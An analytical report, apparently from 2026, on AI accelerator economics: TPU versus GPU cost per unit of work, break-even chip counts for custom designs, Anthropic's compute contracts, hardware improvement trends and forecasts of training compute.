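There are some reasons to expect higher utilisation from TPUs. Nvidia calculates its peak rates from a clock speed that its chips cannot sustain under heavy load. In tests designed to maximise speed, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 reached only about 80% of their peak, and Blackwell GPUs reached between 70% and 80%. Google's PaLM, trained on TPU v4, reached 46.2% of peak, not counting calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Anthropic also employs former Google compiler specialists who know the TPU's software well. But 30% is a rule of thumb for GPU users in general, and engineers who can get 40%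 from a TPU can probably get more than 30% from a GPU.

The comparison also depends on number format, because Ironwood has no faster 4-bit mode, whereas Blackwell runs 4-bit operations about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. If a model works equally well in 4 bits, a GB200 costs about $0.23 per hour for each quadrillion peak operations per second, 34% less than the $0.35 for an Ironwood in 8 bits. Google's eighth-generation TPUs do have faster 4-bit arithmetic.

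Text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and Ironwood's rent per unit of bandwidth is about 35% lower than the GB300's cost. Per gigabyte of memory, the difference is only about 11%, because the GB300 has 288 gigabytes and Ironwood has 192.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this comparison. It sells its cost model and its forecasts of chip orders, and the article advertises that subscribers learned of Anthropic's purchase early. Outsiders can't check the prices directly, because Anthropic blacked out the price per pod in the contracts it published. The comparison dates from November 2025, before Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in volume.

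### How many chips justify a custom design

A custom chip adds fixed costs for design and software, which its owner has to recover through savings on each chip:

**chips needed = fixed design and software cost ÷ saving per chip at equal useful work**

At equal utilisation, an Ironwood does 92% as much 16-bit work as a GB300. The same work on GPUs would cost 0.92 × $2.71, or $2.50 per hour, so the TPU saves $0.90 per hour at Anthropic's rent. Over five years, the saving is about $39,500 per chip.

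None of these companies publishes its fixed costs. If those costs were $1 billion, a company would need about 25,000 chips ($1 billion / $39,500) to break even. This estimate is conservative for a company that designs its own chip, because the $1.60 rent includes Google's profit. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
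| Starting case | $39,500 | 25,000 |
| Fixed cost of $2 billion | $39,500 | 51,000 |
| TPU utilisation of 40%, GPU 30% | $76,000 | 13,000 |
| TPU utilisation of 20%, GPU 30% | $3,000 | 330,000 |
| TPU utilisation of 19%, GPU 30% | Loss | No number is enough |
| TPU useful for 4 of 5 paid years | $17,600 | 57,000 |
| TPU useful for 3 of 5 paid years | Loss of $4,300 | No number is enough |
| One-year delay, GPUs 25% cheaper by then | $12,100 | 82,000 |

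Utilisation has the largest effect. Doubling the fixed cost doubles the number of chips needed to recover it, but lowering the TPU's utilisation from 30% to 20% multiplies that number by 13. SemiAnalysis also finds that Anthropic breaks even with the GB300 at 19% utilisation. Below that, every additional TPU adds to the loss, regardless of the design cost.

The rows on useful life assume that the company owes five years of rent on its TPUs but could have rented GPUs for only as long as it needed them. Under that assumption, TPUs would have to stay useful for at least 3.2 years to keep their cost advantage. If the GPU contract also ran for five years and GPUs became obsolete as quickly, TPUs would keep their advantage. A short useful life is therefore a problem for custom chips mainly if GPUs stay useful longer or have more flexible contracts.

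A delay reduces the saving because GPUs keep improving while the company waits. In the table, Nvidia's next chip does the same work for 25% less, which removes about 70% of the saving. If it did the work for 36% less, there would be no saving left.

A delay costs even more if the company can't find GPUs to use in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, so it earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on them. A TPU costs about $14,000 a year to rent, and at that ratio it supports an average of $24,000 in annual revenue. Going without one for a year would therefore cost Anthropic about $10,000 after rent, a quarter of the five-year saving. This estimate is rough because some compute is used for training and the last chip added may earn less than the average.

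With 600,000 rented TPUs, Anthropic is far above the break-even point in most of these cases. In the starting case, it would save almost $24 billion over five years. Anthropic also doesn't pay directly for chip design. If its only fixed cost were a $100 million software rewrite, it would break even at about 2,500 chips. A company that designs its own chip would need about 25,000, worth more than $600 million at Ironwood's purchase price, which rules out most companies.

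### The case for GPUs

A user without Anthropic's engineers may get much less from a TPU. In late 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the Trillium TPU delivered a fifth as much inference per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues rejected the result because the test used new, poorly tuned software and a list price of $2.70 per hour that no large customer paid. But even with a 50% discount on the TPU, the GPUs would have delivered 2.5 times as much inference per dollar. The test was probably the more realistic guide for a company that depended on public software.

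Meta had similar problems. Some of its research teams used TPUs from 2020 to 2023, but the software never became popular and Meta cancelled the contracts. SemiAnalysis also criticised Google for not publishing the TPU's compiler and the code that runs it, so users couldn't find out why their programs failed. TorchTPU has since made it easier to move PyTorch models to TPUs, though developers still have to rewrite custom kernels.

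GPUs are also easier to resell, because many more companies can use them. Lenders appear to have worried about the resale value of TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover part of the risk that the chips would be worth too little at the end of the lease. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a company with this role now has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

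Resale value alone would not make the GB300 cheaper than the TPU. To make up for the TPU's $39,500 saving, each GPU would have to sell for about $43,000 more than a used TPU after five years, but Epoch AI assumes that even a new B300, the GPU in the GB300, costs only $40,000. Resale is more useful as insurance, since a company whose demand falls after two years can recover more of its money by selling GPUs than by selling TPUs.

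GPU capacity was also available sooner. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It expected to have all of this capacity by December 2026, whereas the TPU capacity it ordered in April starts arriving only in 2027. The full SpaceXAI capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average annual minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead and has underestimated its needs before.

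The SpaceXAI contracts are also more flexible. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, which means SpaceXAI can withdraw the capacity too. This flexibility comes from the contract terms rather than from the use of GPUs.

Google has been slow to find space for TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier can take up to three years. Many smaller cloud companies count Nvidia as an investor, which gives them a reason not to host rival chips. Google has therefore relied on the cloud company Fluidstack and on former cryptocurrency miners that already have power connections, and has promised to cover Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack cannot pay.

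### A second supplier as bargaining power

A company that can run its models on TPUs can also negotiate harder with Nvidia. Patel and colleagues claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs, because Nvidia wanted to keep it as a customer. They say Nvidia invests in AI companies instead of cutting its prices because price cuts would lower its margins and alarm its shareholders.

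The 30% figure appears to count Nvidia's investment as a discount, which is questionable. Nvidia receives shares in return, so the investment lowers OpenAI's costs only to the extent that Nvidia pays more for the shares than other investors would. It is also hard to show that TPUs prompted the investment, since Nvidia benefits from its customers' growth anyway.

A 1% discount on $120.5 billion of GPU capacity would save $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion of fixed costs for a second supplier in the break-even example. Threatening to switch to TPUs can win such a discount only if the buyer's software already runs on them, so a company may reasonably pay to support TPUs even if it ends up buying few. The threat is weaker during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell the same GPUs to someone else.

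Anthropic spreads its work across TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to assign tasks to each. This system took years to build and helps Anthropic control costs and avoid depending on one supplier, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

But buying TPUs makes Anthropic more dependent on a competitor. Google develops the Gemini models, and the prospectus warns that cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Google also bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. Like Amazon's investment, Google's makes Anthropic's purchases weaker evidence that the chips are the best value.

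Anthropic probably has more influence over Broadcom than over Google. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue but only 4% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anthropic is now also leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that partners run for it. It commits to the buildings first and chooses most of the chips later, so it can compare TPUs and GPUs again before each large order.

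## How fast AI chips improve, and where the gains come from

Buyers that choose their chips late, as Anthropic now does, get better ones. The peak computing speed of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that growth comes from better design and manufacturing, and the rest comes from using numbers with fewer bits, more power and more silicon per chip. These other gains either have a limit or cost the buyer more. When running AI agents, recent chips have improved by far more than the increase in their peak speed.

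### Per chip, per watt and per dollar

Epoch AI bases its hardware trends on a database of more than 180 accelerators. It takes their performance from datasheets and their prices partly from news coverage and price archives. The last row of the table uses a different method and comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Measure (peak performance) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
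| Per chip, since 2015 | 1.6 times | 1.5 |
| Per watt | 1.4 times | 2.1 |
| Per dollar, across chip releases since the early 2010s | 1.3 times | 2.5 |
| Per dollar, by money spent since 2023 | 1.5 times | 1.7 |

Performance per chip grows faster than performance per watt or per dollar because each new chip uses more power and costs more. If performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year and performance per watt 1.4-fold, power per chip has to grow by about 14% a year, or 2.9-fold in eight years. Power use in Nvidia's GPUs rose at a fairly similar rate, from 300 watts for the P100 in 2016 to 1,000 for the B200 in 2024.

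Epoch AI's figures for energy efficiency are slightly inconsistent. Its overview of AI chips gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but at 40% a year efficiency doubles in 2.1 years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) supports the 40% figure, reporting a doubling every two years. A doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year, which is closer to Nvidia's recent gains. According to Epoch AI, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Nvidia's chips may therefore have fallen behind the long-run trend, although two chips are weak evidence.

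These rates determine how quickly a chip goes out of date. For leading chips, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By then, at these rates, a new chip would do 2.9 times as much computation per dollar and 3.7 times as much per watt as the old one.

### Why performance per dollar has two doubling times

The 2.5-year figure counts each chip once, at its release price, regardless of how many units it sold. The 1.7-year figure is based on the average performance per dollar across all spending on AI chips in each quarter, adjusted for inflation. That average can change when buyers switch to a different chip, even if no chip has improved.

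Suppose an old chip provides 1 unit of performance per dollar and a new one provides 2. When the new chip takes 10% of spending, the average dollar buys 1.1 units. When it takes 60%, the average dollar buys 1.6, a 45% increase. After everyone has switched, the average stays at 2 until the next chip arrives.

Performance per dollar has followed this pattern since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. The 49% annual rate averages a flat period and a jump, so a different starting year could give quite a different rate. The 49% figure does not show that the technology itself has started to improve faster.

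Average peak performance per dollar also rises when spending shifts from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs, which cost much less per unit of peak performance. The mix of TPUs changes quickly too. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful.

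The release-based rate is the better guide to technical progress, and the spending-based rate is the better guide to what a growing budget buys.

### Annual rates for Google's TPUs

Google's training TPUs allow a check on these trends, because one company designed all of them and published comparable figures. Eight years separate TPU v2 from Ironwood, so

**annual growth = (total gain)^(1/8)**

| | Total gain, 2017–2025 | Growth per year | Total gain in BF16 | Growth per year in BF16 |
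|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate per chip | 100 | 1.8 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Peak rate per watt | 29 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 10 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Chips per pod | 36 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Peak rate per pod | 3,600 | 2.8 | 1,800 | 2.6 |

Within a single number format, TPU performance improved at the same rates Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general, 1.6-fold per chip and 1.4-fold per watt. Google's cost advantage therefore does not come from faster improvement in its chips.

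Pod performance grew 3,600-fold in eight years, or 178% a year. Jouppi and colleagues describe the growth as "nearly 100%" a year, which can't be right, because doubling every year would have given only a 256-fold gain. The 3,600 figure is the reliable one, since it follows directly from the number of chips and their peak rates.

Progress was also uneven. Peak performance per watt rose only 6% between TPU v4 in 2021 and TPU v5p in 2023. Measured only up to TPU v5p, efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year.

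### Dally's thousandfold gain

In a keynote at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally explained how the peak inference rate of a single Nvidia GPU had grown a thousandfold in about ten years. He started with the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and ended with the H100, which can do about 4,000 trillion 8-bit ones. He attributed the gain to four causes:

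| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic, up to whole matrices | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 times |
| Sparsity (skipping half of the weights) | 2 times |
| Product | 1,000 times |

Dally's factor of 16 for number formats matches the reduction in multiplier area, since multiplying numbers a quarter as long takes about a sixteenth of the area. The usual rule that halving the bits doubles throughput gives only a factor of 4, which leaves the other factor of 4 to the remaining causes. How the gains are divided among causes therefore depends partly on which rule is used.

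Little of the gain from using shorter numbers can be repeated. Nvidia has already moved from 8 bits to 4, which leaves 16 possible codes for each number. Designers could halve the length only twice more, even if models worked with single-bit numbers.

Matrix instructions have also delivered most of the energy savings they can. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 20 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiply-add. When the instruction multiplies whole 8-bit matrices on a Tensor Core, this overhead falls to about 16% of the energy for the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would cut the combined energy of overhead and arithmetic by only 14%.

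Chips gain from sparsity only if the model has enough zero weights, and without that gain the thousandfold improvement shrinks to 500-fold. Hardware could skip a larger share of the weights only if developers could train accurate models with that many zeros.

That leaves manufacturing improvements, which can continue but contributed only about 10% a year. The thousandfold gain equals a doubling every year. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, it would be 31-fold, or 1.4-fold a year.

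Dally's list also leaves out the increase in power. The K20X was rated at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so performance per watt rose about 340-fold.

Nvidia has nevertheless kept up the pace since the H100. Rubin's peak training rate is 18 times the H100's, again a doubling every year. A factor of two comes from using 4 bits instead of 8, and another from putting two large pieces of silicon in each GPU. The remaining factor of 4.4, or 1.45-fold a year, comes from better manufacturing, better design and higher power. Nvidia can't keep halving the number of bits, and each additional piece of silicon adds to the cost.

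### The formats behind the 17-fold gain

Number formats also explain much of the H100's 17-fold gain in computation per dollar over the P100, which cost a sixth as much. Epoch AI does not state which formats it compared, but no comparison within a single format comes close:

| Comparison | P100 | H100 | H100 gain per chip | H100 gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the H100 (trillion operations/s) | 21.2 | 1,979 | 93 | 16 |
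| 32-bit on the P100, 16-bit on the H100 | 10.6 | 989 | 93 | 16 |
| 16-bit on both | 21.2 | 989 | 47 | 8 |
| 32-bit on both, without Tensor Cores | 10.6 | 67 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.7 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The 17-fold figure almost certainly compares shorter numbers on the H100 with longer ones on the P100. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 was barely cheaper per operation than the P100, which was released six years earlier, and its memory bandwidth per dollar was about a fifth lower. Nearly all of the gain came from Tensor Cores and shorter numbers, the two largest items on Dally's list.

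The pair is also an unusually favourable one. Doubling every 2.5 years gives only a 5.3-fold gain over six years.

### The accelerator wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University predicted in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialised chips would eventually stop improving. Designers specialise a chip by arranging a given number of transistors to suit one task. For a fixed task, the number of good arrangements is limited, and designers find most of them in the first few generations. After that, further gains depend on more and better transistors, so the chip stops improving when transistors do.

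To test this, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected the datasheets of thousands of chips and built a model of how much performance a chip's transistors make possible. They then separated the effect of design from the effect of manufacturing:

**specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain that the better transistors explain**

If a new chip is 20 times as fast as an old one, and its transistors account for a factor of 10 under the model, the specialisation return is the remaining factor of 2.

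Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to video decoders, graphics on GPUs, neural networks on FPGAs and Bitcoin miners. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case because the calculation never changes. Moving it from general-purpose chips to custom ones brought a huge gain, but later miners improved mostly because of better transistors. Neural networks on FPGAs still gained more from design, as expected in a young field. For their projections, Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres. Chipmakers have since gone further, which delays the limit they predicted but doesn't refute their argument.

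A crude version of their calculation for Nvidia's GPUs divides each chip's peak 16-bit rate by Nvidia's published transistor count, giving the peak arithmetic rate per transistor. This ignores changes in clock speed and power, which their model includes.

| GPU | Transistors (billions) | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | Rate per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 21 | 1.4 |
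| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 125 | 5.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,500 | 12.0 |

The Tensor Core raised the peak rate per transistor fourfold in a single year. From the V100 to the B200, the peak rate grew another 20-fold, with 10 times as many transistors but only twice the rate per transistor. This is roughly the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described.

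Design gains continue, though. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and its peak rate per transistor for 4-bit training is 2.4 times the B200's 4-bit rate. Nvidia achieved part of this gain by specialising the chip further for the shortest number format.

Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing the 3,600-fold growth in pod performance. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument is about what one chip can do, and a factor of 36 in that growth comes from connecting more chips. Building a machine that large took advances in networks and reliability, but 36 times as many chips still cost about 36 times as much, unless each chip gets cheaper.

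The chip itself accounts for the remaining factor of 100. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers contributes a factor of 2, higher power per chip contributes a factor of 3.4, and better efficiency contributes the remaining factor of about 15.

The earlier TPUs support Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument fairly well. The TPU's basic design stayed the same from v2 to v5p, yet its peak 16-bit rate grew tenfold. The number of multiply-add units grew fourfold, from 32,768 to 131,072, and the peak rates imply that the clock sped up 2.5 times, from 0.7 to 1.75 billion cycles per second. Those two factors explain the entire gain, and both depend heavily on smaller, faster transistors.

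The reply shows that a specialised chip can keep improving by 1.6-fold a year for eight years after its basic design has settled. The argument for a wall implies a halt only if transistors had stopped improving, and they had not. Jouppi and colleagues overstate the case when they say their gains came despite the loss of Moore's law. From the P100 to the B200, the number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.1 years, though Nvidia needed a second piece of silicon to keep up that pace. The number per piece doubled every 2.9 years.

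### What peak rates miss

H100-equivalents count only peak 8-bit operations, so they are a poor guide to how fast chips generate text. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

The index rates chips relative to a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack. On the agent workloads it models, that GPU has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its peak 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The two chips came out three years apart, so Nvidia's chips improved 2.9-fold a year in inference capacity and 1.4-fold a year in peak 8-bit rate.

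Agents need an unusual amount of memory because the intermediate results stored for each session grow with its history. Artificial Analysis, which tests chips on recorded coding sessions, finds that these histories grow past 100,000 tokens. The number of agents a system can serve therefore depends on how much memory is left after loading the model.

A calculation using figures for the open model Kimi K2.6 from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how this can multiply the gain. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The stored intermediate results take up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a history of 128,000 tokens. Each user should receive at least 35 tokens per second. To generate one token for every user, the system has to read the weights once and each user's stored results once.

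| | 8 H100s | 8 B300s | 72 B300s (GB300 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory (GB) | 640 | 2,304 | 20,700 |
| Memory left after the weights (GB) | 140 | 1,804 | 20,200 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 27 | 64 | 576 |
| Users served at once | 31 | 297 | 3,560 |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 160 | 1,300 | 1,700 |

The model's weights fill 78% of the memory of eight H100s, which leaves room for only 31 users. In the GB300 rack they fill about 2%, and adding users would slow generation below the required speed before it filled the memory. Each chip in the rack generates about 11 times as many tokens as an H100, although it has only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

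This calculation leaves out both arithmetic and communication between chips, so it should not match Epoch AI's factor of 25 exactly. Communication probably accounts for part of the difference. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the index, a GPU in the 72-GPU rack has 1.9 times the capacity of the same GPU in a group of eight. But in the table, memory alone gives a factor of 1.3.

Real systems also fall short of their specifications, by more on some measures than on others. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic rate but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, though the 30% also reflects delays in moving data between GPUs. At those rates, the roofline formula implies that a program needs about 2.2 times as many operations per byte as the specifications suggest before arithmetic,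 rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed.

The choice of measure also affects estimates of the world's computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated from the index and chip sales that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, an improvement that counting only H100-equivalents would miss.

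The index still depends on the workload it is based on. Short prompts need little memory per user, so older chips are less far behind on them. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. This supports very large gains on agents, but NVIDIA sells the rack and the figure is a best case.

The speed of even one system running one model depends on how many requests it handles at once. In results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack generated 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user received 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, the rack generated 804 tokens per second in total, but each user received 161, and nine out of ten requests got their first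 token within 0.2 seconds. A company that runs agents overnight would choose the first setting, and one that runs a chat service would want something close to the second.

Storage and software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300 GPUs on 512 coding sessions for eight hours. When the server kept intermediate results only in its HBM, it ran out of space and had to recompute many of them, and this recomputation made up 60% of its work on prompts. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised its output 3.7-fold on the same GPUs.

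## From better chips to forecasts of training compute

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, the number of operations used to train one model. The rest has come from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Growth from both of these sources will probably slow by about 2028, and training compute would then grow roughly as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Better chips would account for a larger share of that slower growth.

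### Four factors

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time**

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used this formula for models whose papers gave too little detail to count the operations directly. For AlexNet, it assumed 33% utilisation and came within 10% of a direct count. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives similar figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. At the same utilisation, that run would have taken 97 days.

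| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (trained 2022) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 24,000 | 12,000 times |
| Peak rate per chip (trillion operations/s) | 1.58 | 300 | 190 times |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 33% | 33% | none |
| Time (days) | 5.5 | 97 | 18 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 million times |

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the increase are calculated from their logarithms, which add up to the total. On that scale, the number of chips accounts for 54% of the increase, faster chips for 30% and the longer run for 16%. Faster chips were still essential, because OpenAI would have needed about 4.6 million of AlexNet's gaming cards to finish GPT-4 in the same time.

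### A quarter from better chips

Epoch AI divided growth the same way for the largest models published since 2018, fitting a separate growth rate to each factor. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, rounds the resulting shares to 40%, 27% and 33%. The last column of the table applies those shares to the latest estimate of total growth, fivefold a year since 2020.

| Factor | Growth per year in the fit | Share of total growth | Growth per year if the total is 5 times |
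|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% | 1.9 times |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% | 1.5 times |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% | 1.7 times |

Each figure in the last column is 5 raised to the power of the share, so faster chips contribute 5^0.27, or about 1.5. This assumes the shares have stayed the same. The shares also vary somewhat with the choice of models. If the analysis uses the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips explains 48% of the growth. If the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year.

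Utilisation adds little to the total growth. Only 22 of the models had a utilisation estimate, and among those it rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left utilisation out because the sample was so small.

The cost of training offers a check on the contribution of chips. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Since training compute grows 5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. This is slightly less than the 1.5-fold growth in speed per chip because newer chips cost more. More chips and longer runs together raise the number of chip-hours only 3.2-fold a year, so each chip-hour becomes about 8% more expensive.

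### Four years without better chips

At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises 5^4 = 625-fold in four years. If chips stopped improving and developers spent the same amount of money, the increase would be smaller. Using the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar since 2023:

**(5 / 1.49)^4 ≈ 127**

Better chips therefore make the four-year increase in training compute about five times as large. On the present trend, training compute grows 127-fold in three years. If chip progress stopped completely, the same growth would take about four years.

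The result depends on which measure of chip progress applies to training. With the slower rate of 1.3-fold, measured across chip releases, the increase without better chips would be 219-fold. With the 1.43-fold rate, measured from training costs, it would be 150-fold.

The calculation also assumes that the price of compute does not affect how much developers spend. After four years without progress, a given amount of compute would cost 4.9 times as much as on the trend. Developers might raise their budgets to keep up with rivals, or decide that large runs were no longer worth the money. If the amount of compute they bought were inversely proportional to the square root of the price, it would still grow 281-fold. If it were inversely proportional to the price to the power of 1.5, it would grow only 57-fold. The rapid rise in AI spending since 2023 suggests that buyers respond strongly to what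 compute can do for them, which makes the lower figure more plausible. In that case, better chips matter more than the simple calculation implies.

### How much of the supply one run can take

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as training compute. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and the data do not yet include sales of Nvidia's Rubin.

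Higher spending and better chips together explain the 2.5-fold rate. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips gives about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, better chips provide 43% of the growth in new capacity, compared with 27% of the growth in training compute. Their share is smaller for training compute because it can also grow when developers run the same chips for more months or take chips from someone else, neither of which increases total capacity.

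If training runs grow fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles each year. That share is still small. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At 33% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, they could do about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, so Grok 4 would have taken 0.3% of that. If the share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over eight years.

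The practical limit is much closer, because no developer controls the whole supply or can use all of its own chips for one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with 12% of the supply can devote a quarter of its yearly capacity to a single run, that run could use 3% of the world's capacity, ten times Grok 4's share. The trend would reach that level in just over three years.

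The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as quickly, that point comes sooner.

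Serving users also competes with training for the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough, partly because a small model needs much less computation per token than a large one. But a developer that cannot serve all its paying customers has a strong reason to hold back chips from its next training run.

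### Larger sites and longer runs

Most large training runs have used chips at a single site, so the growth of data centres sets a second limit. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in chips' performance per watt.

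Even 3.3-fold growth is slower than the fivefold trend, and longer training runs have made up the difference. Cottier expects no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then restore the trend, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The table extends the fivefold trend from Grok 4 and shows how long the largest site would take to complete a run of the expected size, again assuming 33% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

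| | November 2026 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on the fivefold trend (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| Largest site | Colossus 2 | Hyperion |
| Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Days needed with every chip | 100 | 270 |

A run in early 2028 would therefore occupy all of Hyperion for nine months and finish well after the date needed to stay on trend. Training in 8-bit numbers could halve the time. Developers could also join several sites, though communication between them would be slower.

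Nine months is also about the longest run that makes economic sense. A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can start earlier and train for longer, but then has to use older chips and older training methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, the useful result of a run that lasts T years is proportional to

**T × g^(−T)**

This is largest when T = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that each year training methods become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, so g is about 4.05. The best run length is therefore 1/ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The optimum is fairly broad, since a 4-month run and a 16-month run would each achieve about 79% of the best result. Faster progress in chips or methods makes the best run shorter.

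Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Once they stop growing, growth in training compute slows from fivefold a year to between 3-fold and 3.6-fold, depending on the estimate of how fast training times had been lengthening. Developers can offset this only by adding chips even faster.

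### How earlier forecasts turned out

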